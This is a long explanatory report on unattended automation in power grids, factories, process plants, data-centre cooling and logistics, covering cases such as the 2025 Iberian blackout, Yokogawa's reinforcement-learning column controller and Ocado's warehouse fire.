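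The controller designed by Straub and colleagues acts every two seconds, but a generator takes 45 seconds to respond to a command. If the controller used only the present flow, it would detect that the line was still overloaded and keep ordering the same cut in generation. It therefore accounts for the commands it has already sent and predicts at least 22 steps ahead, long enough to cover the delay. It also uses the battery, which responds in one second, in preference to cutting generation.

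Sometimes no action can clear the overload in time. The controller then allows some excess flow but minimizes it, so the calculation still produces an answer. After a fault, a line can carry excess power for a short time, for example an extra 15 MW for one minute. If the overload lasts longer, the line disconnects automatically, and its power moves to other lines and may overload them too.

*Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes RTE's plan for three pilot zones in 2020. A local controller would send orders every five seconds without using forecasts. A separate scheduler would look further ahead, empty the batteries before expected congestion, and check that the grid could survive the loss of any one component. *Projects for Digital Flexibilities to Optimize the Existing and Future Physical Infrastructure* (Ogasawara, Ohno and colleagues,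 2026) reports that RTE later tested congestion management with storage inside NAZA during this experiment, called Ringo.

The layers also limit the damage from a communication failure. If a NAZA lost contact with its wind farms, it couldn't reduce their output, but the protection relays below it should still disconnect an overloaded line. That would protect the equipment, although the NAZA is meant to prevent such disconnections.

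The number of NAZA in service is growing quickly. RTE (2026) reports 8 at the end of 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. CRE counts 3 at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. It has set RTE targets of 10 more in each of 2025 and 2026 and 15 more in each of 2027 and 2028. If RTE meets them, it will have 65 by CRE's count, or 68 by its own, at the end of 2028.

NAZA is a good candidate for running unattended because its wrong decisions usually cost little. If it cuts output too much, some clean electricity is lost and RTE compensates the producer. CRE puts the cost of such cuts at about €15 million a year, while RTE's policy of building a smaller network and accepting occasional cuts saved about €1.8 billion of investment between 2021 and 2024. These figures cover the whole policy, of which NAZA is only one part. However, the waste is growing. RTE provisionally estimates that France lost between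 0.52% and 0.66% of its renewable output to network limits in 2024, above the national objective of 0.3%.

The controller also can't reduce generation that it doesn't control. Solar capacity on the low-voltage network of Enedis, the main French distribution company, grew from 5.5 GW in 2021 to 11.5 GW in 2024, and most of it can't be controlled remotely. CRE warns that in some places, reducing output from the larger, controllable farms is no longer enough to clear an overload.

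### Feeders that restore themselves

Distribution companies have automated another local decision, which is how to reconnect customers after a fault on a feeder. When a tree falls on a line, the breaker at the substation opens and everyone on the feeder loses power. It usually recloses once or twice, because many faults clear by themselves. If the fault is still there, the automatic scheme goes through four steps:

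1. Sensors along the feeder report whether they detected the surge of current. On a simple feeder, the fault lies between the last sensor that did and the first that didn't.
2. The software opens the switches on both sides of the fault.
3. It closes the substation breaker, which restores customers between the substation and the fault.
4. It checks whether a neighbouring feeder has spare capacity. If so, it closes a switch between the two feeders and restores the customers beyond the fault.

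Suppose a feeder has four sections with 500 customers each, a fault hits the second section, and the repair takes two hours. Without switching, all 2,000 customers lose power for 120 minutes, a total of 240,000 customer-minutes. If automatic switching restores the other three sections in one minute, the total is 61,500, about 74% less.

Actual savings have been smaller. The US Department of Energy (2014), in *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration*, examined 266 operations at five utilities over a year. It estimated that these operations reduced the number of customers interrupted by up to 45% and customer-minutes of interruption by up to 51%. Savings can be limited when a neighbouring feeder lacks spare capacity or when a feeder has too few switches to isolate a small section.

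The work suits automation because it is frequent, local and easy to check, and because delays prolong power cuts. The main danger is to repair crews, so a company has to disable automatic reclosing wherever people are working on the line. Cost also limits how widely companies automate it. CRE explains that French distribution companies weigh the price of fitting remote controls at a local substation against the likelihood of faults and the number of customers affected, and only a small minority of these substations have them.

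### What operators still decide

People still decide when to take lines out of service for repair. Part of this is negotiating with other companies, and an optimisation program can't reach those agreements for them. RTE, the French grid operator, wants to schedule its largest works up to five years ahead, but power-station owners share their maintenance plans less than 17 months ahead and can change the dates on their own up to three months before a shutdown. When the two sides agree, the savings can be large. RTE avoided any extra cost when it replaced the cables on one line in central France by doing the work while reactors at the Civaux nuclear plant were shut for their ten-year inspections.

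Operators also handle much of the congestion on the main grid. They may reconfigure the network, or pay one plant to reduce its output and another to increase it, which is called redispatching. France redispatched about 2 TWh in 2024, and RTE expects up to 8 TWh a year by 2035. Germany redispatched between 24 and 32 TWh a year from 2020 to 2023. There is a strong case for keeping a person in the loop, because a mistake on the main grid can affect several countries and the best action depends on what neighbouring operators are doing. But as the volume grows, each operator will have less time for each decision. Researchers are testing learned controllers and language models for some of this work. Enedis plans a more modest step, a tool for its regional control rooms from 2027 that helps staff find overloads and ways to relieve them.

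Human operators also still restore the grid after a blackout, because blackouts are rare, the equipment may be damaged, and each step changes the conditions for the next.

People still make other decisions mainly because nobody has automated them. In Spain, these included when to switch the equipment that limits the voltage on the high-voltage grid. The switching is simple and easy to reverse, and on most days operators have plenty of time to do it by hand.

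### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated, and their final report was published in March 2026 by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first driven by rising voltage.

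Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power. Connecting a shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power, lowers the voltage.

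The timeline combines the account in Power Magazine with the panel's own briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation disturb the grid. Spanish and French operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which calms the oscillations but raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb quickly. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
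| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are now disconnected. |
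| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses. |

Slow manual action was one of the causes. At 12:32, operators had connected about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors. They had disconnected some of the others minutes earlier because the voltage had been too low during the oscillations. The first large disconnection came 57 seconds after the voltage began rising rapidly. In that time, an operator would have had to notice the rise, decide that it would continue, choose reactors and connect them. According to pv magazine, operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied.

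It is less certain that automatic reactors would have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reactive power margin could have stopped the cascade, and the unused reactors would have provided some of that margin. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that its reactors worked correctly but couldn't replace the continuous voltage control that some generators failed to provide. The company stands to benefit from this argument, but the technical point is reasonable because a reactor of this kind can only be connected or disconnected, while a generator can adjust its reactive power smoothly as the voltage changes.

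The panel found that several large conventional plants met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time, and Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty for this. Bialek (2026) counts only ten conventional plants providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south, where the cascade began. Renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, as the rules then required. When a plant that was absorbing reactive power cut its output, it also absorbed less, which pushed the voltage up. For example, a plant that produced 100 MW and absorbed 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 units after halving its output.

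Automatic disconnections then turned high voltage into a blackout. Relays disconnected wind and solar plants to protect the plants' equipment, but each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event makes many units fail together. Some relays were set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some tripped instantly when a short delay might have let the peak pass. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

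Even correct settings left little room for error. Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV.

In the Iberian blackout, automatic load shedding worked as designed but didn't stop the collapse. Its relays disconnect customers when frequency drops, but the frequency dropped only after high voltage had disconnected the generators. Disconnecting customers can also raise the voltage, because their equipment stops absorbing reactive power and the lines carry less power. More inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, wouldn't have prevented the collapse either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values".

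The blackout supports automating the reactors, since connecting one is easy to undo and the voltage rose faster than people could respond. It doesn't support automation in general, because most of the disconnections in the last 30 seconds were automatic and made matters worse. Automatic devices can also be slow. According to Bialek, voltage control was too slow that day partly because transformers that adjust voltage automatically have built-in delays to prevent unnecessary switching. An automatic reactor would need similar delays, or it might keep connecting and disconnecting as the voltage moved around its threshold. Engineers would have to allow for fast voltage rises when setting those delays.

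The panel's recommendations follow the same division. It recommends that grid operators automate shunt reactors and see their reactive power margins in real time. It also recommends that generators adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and that operators check that protection settings suit the whole system. In the panel's view, Spain should keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, and defence plans should cover fast changes in voltage as well as low frequency. The recommendations are voluntary, but Bialek reports that the Spanish operator has begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage.

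People had to rebuild the grid afterwards, with help from the connections to France and Morocco. Attempts to restart from local power stations failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, and operators had to restore power there from neighbouring areas. Telephone links to distribution companies and power plants failed, and solar generation that nobody could control destabilised the small islands of restored supply. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. The panel recommends realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years, and voice links that work for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network.

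## What runs unattended in factories, process plants and cooling systems?

A factory owner can rebuild the workplace around the machines, while grid operators have to cope with whatever weather and demand arrive. An enclosed production line keeps people and weather out. Parts arrive in the same place and position, so a robot can repeat one movement thousands of times a day. Sensors can measure every part, so a fault shows up after one bad piece rather than a whole night of them. Most lines can also stop safely. If a gripper drops a part, the line stops and the company loses some output.

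A machine can carry out a known task unattended while people still decide what the task is. For example, a machine tool can cut the same bracket all night from a program that an engineer wrote and tested, but people nearly always decide whether to make the bracket at all and whether to accept a cheaper alloy for it. Learned controllers make some operating decisions, such as how far to open a valve or how cold to make the water, while people choose the product, the targets and the limits.

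### Lights-out factories

Lights-out manufacturing is production with nobody on the factory floor, so the lights can be off. The best-known example is Fanuc, a Japanese company that uses robots to build industrial robots. The magazine Business 2.0 reported in 2003 that Fanuc's robots built about 50 robots every 24 hours and could work unsupervised for as long as 30 days. People still cite the 30-day figure, but it is more than twenty years old and is a maximum rather than a typical run.

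Philips makes electric shavers in Drachten, in the Netherlands. A New York Times reporter who visited in 2012 found 128 robot arms working three shifts a day, every day of the year. The factory still had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as a Philips plant in China that did the same work largely by hand.

"Lights-out" therefore often describes part of a factory or part of the day. If a machine shop's staff load 40 blocks of metal at 6 p.m. and each takes 15 minutes to cut, the machine can run for ten hours, provided that its cutting tools last that long and it has somewhere to put the finished parts.

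Faults also limit how long equipment can run unattended. If stops occur at random, on average once every M hours, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−t/M). A machine that stops on average once every 20 hours has a 61% chance of getting through the ten-hour night. A line of ten such machines, any of which can halt it, has a less than 1% chance. To have an even chance of running for 30 days, a line would have to average more than 1,000 hours between stops that need a person. Storage between machines helps because the rest of the line can keep working while one machine recovers.

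People also do maintenance and changeovers. To switch a line to a different product, somebody has to fit new grippers, load new programs and check the first pieces. A shaver factory can spread that work over a very large number of identical parts, but a workshop that makes 20 of one thing and 50 of another can't, even if its robots are just as good.

### Injuries inside the robot area

At Drachten, Philips kept the robot arms in glass cages because they moved fast enough to injure the people supervising them. The usual safeguard is a fence with a gate that cuts power to the robots when somebody opens it. This works well while the robots are running normally, but people have to go inside to make repairs and clear blockages. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, went behind the fence to work on a robot that he hadn't fully switched off. Its arm pushed him into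 another machine and killed him.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths over 26 years, or fewer than two a year. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them. In 78% of the deaths, a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. Layne searched death records for keywords, which may have missed some deaths, and the count excludes people who survived their injuries.

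People spend less time near moving robots when routine production runs without them, but their remaining visits are the dangerous ones. Clearing a blockage by hand several times a shift may be riskier than anything the robot does in normal running. Remote operation adds another danger, because someone restarting the line from elsewhere may not see a colleague inside the fence. The worker who goes in therefore needs to be able to disconnect the power in a way nobody else can reverse, such as by padlocking the switch.

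### Yokogawa's controller for a distillation column

Chemical plants were heavily automated long before anybody used learned controllers in them. The standard method is PID control (proportional-integral-derivative), which sets a valve according to the gap between a measurement and its target:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here u is the valve setting and e is the gap, for example how far a tank's liquid level is below its target. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to gaps that have built up over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers choose the three constants. Some plants add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict the process and adjust the PID targets.

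At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, neither method could control two valves on a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids with different boiling points. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady, because swings could spoil the product, and they wanted to use as much waste heat as possible to heat the column, because steam is expensive. Yokogawa (2022), the control-systems company that took on the job, explains that rain or snow could disturb the column by suddenly changing the air temperature. PID copes badly with several disturbances at once, and APC copes badly with rapid vaporisation or large changes in the raw material. Operators therefore adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article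 produced with Yokogawa's support.

Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score called the reward, and gradually favours the actions that score well. A simple reward for this column might be:

reward = −(level error)² − w × steam used

The weight w sets how much steam matters compared with a steady level. If engineers set w too high, the controller can score well by saving steam while the level drifts. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose university developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, says reward design is the key to the method.

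The plant's owner at the time, JSR, worked with Yokogawa for 18 months before and during the trial. They trained the controller on a simulator of the plant, where its early mistakes could do no harm. They then checked it against past records, including how it responded to problems, and against live data, with experienced operators judging its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. The controller moved the valves itself only after that. Fixed rules limited its actions, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block an unsafe action) stayed active. Operators could switch back to ordinary control at any time.

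The controller ran continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody took over by hand, and every batch met its specification. Operators would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time at the old rate of one every 15 minutes. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't considered. This is an example of Bainbridge's problem, since the operators had the authority to intervene but couldn't easily tell an unfamiliar good decision from a bad one.

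Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control over about a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. According to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, so the percentage saving for the whole plant must be smaller. The figure comes from the seller and its customer, who compared the controller with earlier manual operation, not with a second column run manually at the same time.

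Yokogawa's accounts are less consistent about how well the controller handled changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after engineers modified equipment during a maintenance shutdown. The later case study describes a new, more stable version that went into use after the shutdown in spring 2022. If both accounts refer to the same shutdown, the claim that the controller adapted to the modifications is much weaker.

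ENEOS Materials, which took over JSR's rubber business in 2022, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. One of its managers, Yoshiro Sakura, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. The controller keeps the level within 5% of the target, and the plant's staff want to reduce this to about 2%. Sakura's team chose the column because they wanted a task with a clear goal and good data that still needed frequent attention, and they left PID and APC in place wherever those worked. That makes the result more useful to other plants with similar tasks. However, four years on one chosen column can't show how often such controllers would fail across many plants.

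Yokogawa has since moved to a more hazardous process. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several of its controllers were running acid gas removal at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Acid gas includes hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. A liquid called an amine absorbs the acid gas from the natural gas, and heating the amine with steam then releases it. Yokogawa and Aramco trained the controllers on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. In early results, the process used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, but Yokogawa published these figures before the detailed evaluation was complete.

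### Google's data-centre cooling

A controller can keep a data centre's servers cool enough with many different combinations of settings. Running the cooling towers harder, for example, uses more power in the towers but less in the chillers. In 2016 Google started using a system from its AI laboratory DeepMind that recommended settings to the staff. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this saved around 40% of the energy used by those cooling systems.

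The operators themselves asked for more automation. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore let the software control several data centres directly. Every five minutes, the system went through these steps:

1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to Google's cloud.
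2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded actions that it wasn't confident about or that broke the operators' safety limits, and picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The control system at the data centre checked that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

If the AI broke a safety constraint anyway, the system automatically moved to a neutral state. Fixed rules took over whenever the site left AI control, with a smooth transfer to avoid abrupt changes in equipment settings. Operators could override the AI at any time, which makes this a human-on-the-loop arrangement. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result.

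Those savings, measured as the power needed for each unit of cooling, grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to more training data. However, their baseline was the sites' own past performance, so other changes at the data centres could have contributed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites criticism that Google's earlier 40% figure lacked peer review and that others couldn't reproduce it. According to the same paper, there is better documentation for another Google result, a 17.9% cost reduction from model predictive control, the method RTE uses for its overloaded lines.

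### A fairer test in two buildings

Engineers from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane later tested a similar controller much more carefully. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes their three-month trials at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's fixed-rule controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and similar demand for cooling. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so savings might be larger in a typical building.

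The controller considered about 100,000 possible actions at each step. It removed any that broke one of 59 fixed limits, then used several neural networks to predict whether the rest would cause trouble later. An action stayed on the list only if:

μ + α·σ ≤ u

Here μ is the average prediction for a quantity such as water temperature, σ is how much the networks' predictions differ, α is a caution factor and u is the limit. Suppose the limit is 9°C and α is 2. An action with an average prediction of 8.6°C and a σ of 0.1°C scores 8.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 8.8°C and passes. Another with an average prediction of 8.4°C but a σ of 0.4°C scores 8.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 9.2°C and fails. A bad action can still pass if all the networks are wrong in the same way.

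This nearly happened in a less obvious form. The fixed-rule controller had used the same settings for long periods, so its records contained little evidence of what other settings would do. Networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the weather and the load alone. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing settings. The team caught the fault by changing one setting at a time, for example moving a chiller's temperature target by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as an engineer would expect.

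Writing down the limits was also difficult. Facility managers could recognise unacceptable situations, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Sometimes their limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Sensor readings also drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Luo and colleagues report that the learned controller kept within its predicted limits about as often as the fixed-rule one, and that both broke some limits that the team had set too tightly. These results are tolerable for air conditioning but would be poor for a system that protects lives.

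### Cooling since 2018

Google has published little about how its controller has performed since. The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting the cooling in Google's data centres. Google gives a fleet-wide power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for 2025, meaning that for every 100 units of electricity used for computing, its data centres used 9 for everything else. Good buildings and equipment also contribute to that figure. Little is left to save, because even if all 9 units went on cooling, cutting them by 30% would save 2.7 units out of 109.

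Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 account, now runs Phaidra, which sells learned controllers for cooling. Phaidra (2026) describes tests in data centres that train AI models, where thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. An ordinary PID controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which takes three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller measures the electricity going into the racks and responds in under ten seconds. Phaidra claims that this cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80%, so a spike of 8 degrees above the target would shrink to 2 degrees or less. The cloud company CoreWeave is extending the controller to all of its liquid-cooled data centres.

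Some of that improvement may come from the power readings, which the PID control in Phaidra's tests lacked. Engineers could also feed these readings into a fixed-rule controller. Phaidra suggests that data centres can run with warmer water because they no longer need to overcool as a precaution. Warmer water saves energy, but it leaves the servers closer to overheating if the controller fails.

Other companies are at an earlier stage. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a Japanese proof of concept that was due to begin in July 2026. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulator for developing liquid-cooling controllers, similarly proposes a trial period in "shadow mode", when the controller receives live data and records what it would have done while the existing system continues to run the cooling. The controller would then run a non-critical part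 of the site under supervision.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what an operator's own site would save. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. Buyers can reasonably try these controllers, but they should probably expect savings closer to the 9% and 13% measured in the alternate-day trials than to Google's 40%.

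### Plants that can't simply stop

The cooling controllers and the distillation column all had a fallback. It is harder to provide one for other processes, because stopping everything at once can cause damage.

| Process | If everything stops at once | What the plant needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot assembly line | parts wait on the line | a stop button and a fenced area |
| Data-centre cooling | servers may overheat within minutes | a simple controller that keeps cooling |
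| Heat-producing chemical reaction | the mixture may keep heating itself | emergency cooling or a way to halt the reaction |
| Glass furnace | molten glass hardens and can ruin the furnace | backup heat until repairs are finished |

Start-up and shutdown are particularly hard to automate. They happen rarely, so a learned controller has few examples to train on, and they take the equipment through temperatures and levels it never reaches in normal running. In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower by hand. The US Chemical Safety Board found that they filled it for hours without letting liquid out. The tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall, but its level instrument covered only the bottom few metres and showed the level falling while the liquid kept rising. The tower overflowed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people.

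People were operating the tower when the accident happened, so it isn't evidence that people should do this work. But a learned controller that relied on the same instrument could have made the same mistake, and 35 days or even four years of steady running at Yokkaichi would not reveal that risk. An independent high-level switch that stopped the flow into the tower would have helped whether a person or a controller was operating it.

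### Yggdrasil: operators on shore

Oil companies have a strong reason to take people off offshore platforms, where a fire or a helicopter crash can kill many at once. Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, is building three platforms for its Yggdrasil field, more than 150 kilometres out in the North Sea. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, describes the plan in POWER. Two will normally have nobody on board, and Aker BP hopes to leave the third, Hugin A, without a crew for periods. Operators will run all three from a control room in Stavanger.

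These operators will work remotely but still watch the process and make decisions. Koch expects AI to give them warnings, ranked lists of actions and shift plans while they keep the final authority. In the long run, Aker BP wants start-up to need only one button. Koch says this is difficult because pumps, compressors and underground drives have to start in an exact order while the pressure in the wells changes from day to day. One wrong step can lose as much as a week of production or force the company to fly technicians out by helicopter.

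Moving operators to shore protects them but gives them less information about the equipment. Someone on a platform can hear a failing pump or smell a leak, while someone in Stavanger has only the instruments and cameras that the designers installed. The platforms also have to reach a safe state by themselves if the connection to shore fails. Aker BP plans to start production in 2027, so there is no operating record yet of how long Hugin A can go without a crew.

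## What runs unattended in warehouses, freight and stock ordering?

The risks of logistics software depend on whether it moves goods or makes decisions about them. A robot that carries shelves can hit somebody, while a program that orders stock can make the same mistake in a thousand shops overnight.

Whether machines that move goods can run unattended depends heavily on how far the company controls their surroundings. A warehouse owner can keep people off the floor where robots work, but a trucking company has no control over who else uses a motorway.

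| System | Who else may be in the way | What the machine decides | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse robots | repair staff | tasks, routes, braking | pack, repair, clear blockages |
| Container terminals | truck drivers, dock workers | where to stack containers and how to move them | run most quay cranes, guide some containers into place |
| Mine haul trucks | staff in other vehicles | steering, speed, stopping | drive the excavators, watch from a control room |
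| Ore trains | track workers, traffic at crossings | speed and braking | watch from a control room, recover broken-down trains |
| Trucks on public roads | anybody | all of the driving, including pulling over | watch remotely, load, repair |

### Warehouse robots and the Ocado fire

Warehouse robots work on the largest scale of these systems. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot.

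At the British online supermarket Ocado, robots drive along the top of a grid and lift crates of groceries from the stacks underneath. More than 1,000 of them worked at its warehouse in Erith, south-east London, in 2021. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* puts the site's capacity at up to 150,000 orders a week. On 16 July that year, three robots collided and started a fire. Although the robots run unattended, about 800 staff were in the building and had to leave.

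Nobody was hurt. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the fire was under control at 02:17, more than 13 hours after the call at 12:42. About 100 firefighters attended. The Grocer reports that Ocado cancelled thousands of orders or moved them to other sites. If the warehouse were running at full capacity, each lost day would affect about 21,000 orders.

Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) reports that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid and that the site was at least partly operating again two days later. The company credits its fire protection, most of which it added after a safety review in 2019. Earlier in 2019, a fire that began with an electrical fault had destroyed its Andover warehouse. The smaller loss at Erith suggests that the new protection worked, but two fires with different causes are weak evidence.

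Stopping the robots doesn't put out a fire. At Erith, sprinklers, barriers and an evacuation plan provided the protection, and none of these depended on the software that steered the robots. The fire is weak evidence of how often such robots collide, because Ocado's statement doesn't give the distance they drive or the number of smaller collisions.

### Automated container terminals

At a container terminal, a quay crane lifts a container off the ship, a vehicle carries it to the yard, and another crane stacks it there for an outside truck or train to collect. Port Economics, Management and Policy, an online textbook, lists 71 terminals with some automation in mid-2024, out of about 850 of relevant size, though it describes its inventory as partial. The 71 make up 8.3% of the terminals but 14.7% of the land area, because large terminals automate more often.

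Most of these terminals automate only part of the work. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* lists 50 semi-automated terminals, the most common type. In these, machines stack the containers, but people drive the vehicles between the quay and the yard. Other terminals automate those vehicles too, and a few also have remote-controlled or automated quay cranes.

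Remote staff often do the most delicate part of a container lift. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes equipment that moves a container by itself until a person, in the cabin or in an office, guides it through the last few inches. This division is sensible because a truck driver may be close by and trucks don't always park in exactly the same place.

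Keeping people away from the cranes should make a terminal safer. At a terminal in Norfolk, Virginia, a physical barrier between the stacking cranes and the trucks collecting containers reduces the chance of heavy equipment hitting somebody, according to S&P Global. Port operators and other industry figures interviewed by GAO agreed that separation can improve safety. But there is little good data on injuries. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) reports that a 2021 review of automated ports by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found hardly any robust evidence of a significant overall improvement.

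The Forum concluded that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts", and that a port's location, size and organisation affect productivity more than automation does. Automation reduces labour costs but requires more expensive equipment, so whether it saves money depends largely on local wages.

An older survey by the consultancy McKinsey, quoted on the blog Jabberwocking, found that automated ports had 15 to 35% lower operating expenses but 7 to 15% lower productivity. One executive told McKinsey that quay cranes at fully automated terminals averaged a little over 20 container moves an hour, compared with more than 35 at many conventional ones. A ship that needs 3,000 moves and has five cranes would spend about 27 hours at the quay at 22 moves an hour per crane, and about 16 hours at 37. People still controlled most quay cranes at automated terminals,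 so the delay probably came partly from the machines that carried containers to and from the cranes.

However, Jabberwocking also cites figures for Los Angeles and Long Beach, where two automated terminals had the ports' shortest cargo turn times, less than half those of traditional terminals. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a terminal could plausibly hand over containers quickly on the land side but unload ships slowly.

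The groups that pay for studies also have a stake in the results. ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals* says the Spanish transport research centre CENIT found that recent data pointed to reduced productivity. PortNews' *Automation?* reports that dockworkers' and transport workers' unions commissioned a CENIT study, possibly the same one, that reached a similar conclusion. Employers have published more favourable figures through the Pacific Maritime Association. GAO, which has no stake in the dispute, searched for studies published since 2018 and didn't find enough to draw broad conclusions.

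The Forum attributes the varied results to how steady a terminal's traffic is. Automation suits a terminal with steady, guaranteed traffic, such as one that serves the surrounding region, but is less suited to a transhipment terminal, where containers move from one ship to another in volumes that change a lot. A manager can call in extra dock workers for a busy day more easily than extra cranes, and very large ships have made the peaks higher. If that is right, a port can automate safely and still lose money because it has given up flexibility it needed.

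### Mine haul trucks

Driverless haul trucks have worked commercially in open-pit mines since 2008, carrying rock from excavators to crushers or dumps, and mines now use well over a thousand of them. The roads are private, but they move as the digging progresses, and rain can change their surface within minutes. Each truck follows a mapped route by satellite positioning and stops for obstacles. A central program assigns it to an excavator, which a person usually drives. Control-room staff handle cases the truck can't resolve, such as a rock on the road that may not be safe to pass.

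The main argument for these trucks is that nobody is in the cab. Mining & Quarry World cites Western Australia's mining regulator, which found that the most common injuries on mine sites in 2022 came from vehicles rolling over and people falling while climbing on or off them. The magazine infers that driverless vehicles should reduce injuries. This is reasonable for drivers, but mechanics still have to climb onto the trucks. A ranking of injuries also can't show how much safer the mines became. Measuring that would require comparing injuries per hour worked or per tonne moved, before and after the change, at otherwise similar mines.

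### Rio Tinto's ore trains

Rio Tinto, a mining company, has run about 50 driverless trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia since 2019. Its system, AutoHaul, controls each train's speed and brakes on the way from the mines to the ports, and staff watch from a control centre in Perth. A railway is simpler than a road because a train can't steer and the signalling should keep trains apart. However, a loaded ore train is so heavy that it needs a long distance to stop and does great damage in a collision.

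There have been several accidents, although nobody was hurt in any of these:

- In September 2022, the rear wagons of a train left the track on the line from the Gudai-Darri mine. AMSJ's *Mining giant investigates driverless vehicle accident* reports that repairs closed the line for more than a week.
- In June 2023, about 30 wagons derailed near the port of Dampier, on one of the two lines to the export ports, according to *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed*.
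- In May 2024, a driverless train ran into a stationary one about 80 km from Karratha. Creamer Media's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* says that the crash affected 22 wagons and three locomotives.

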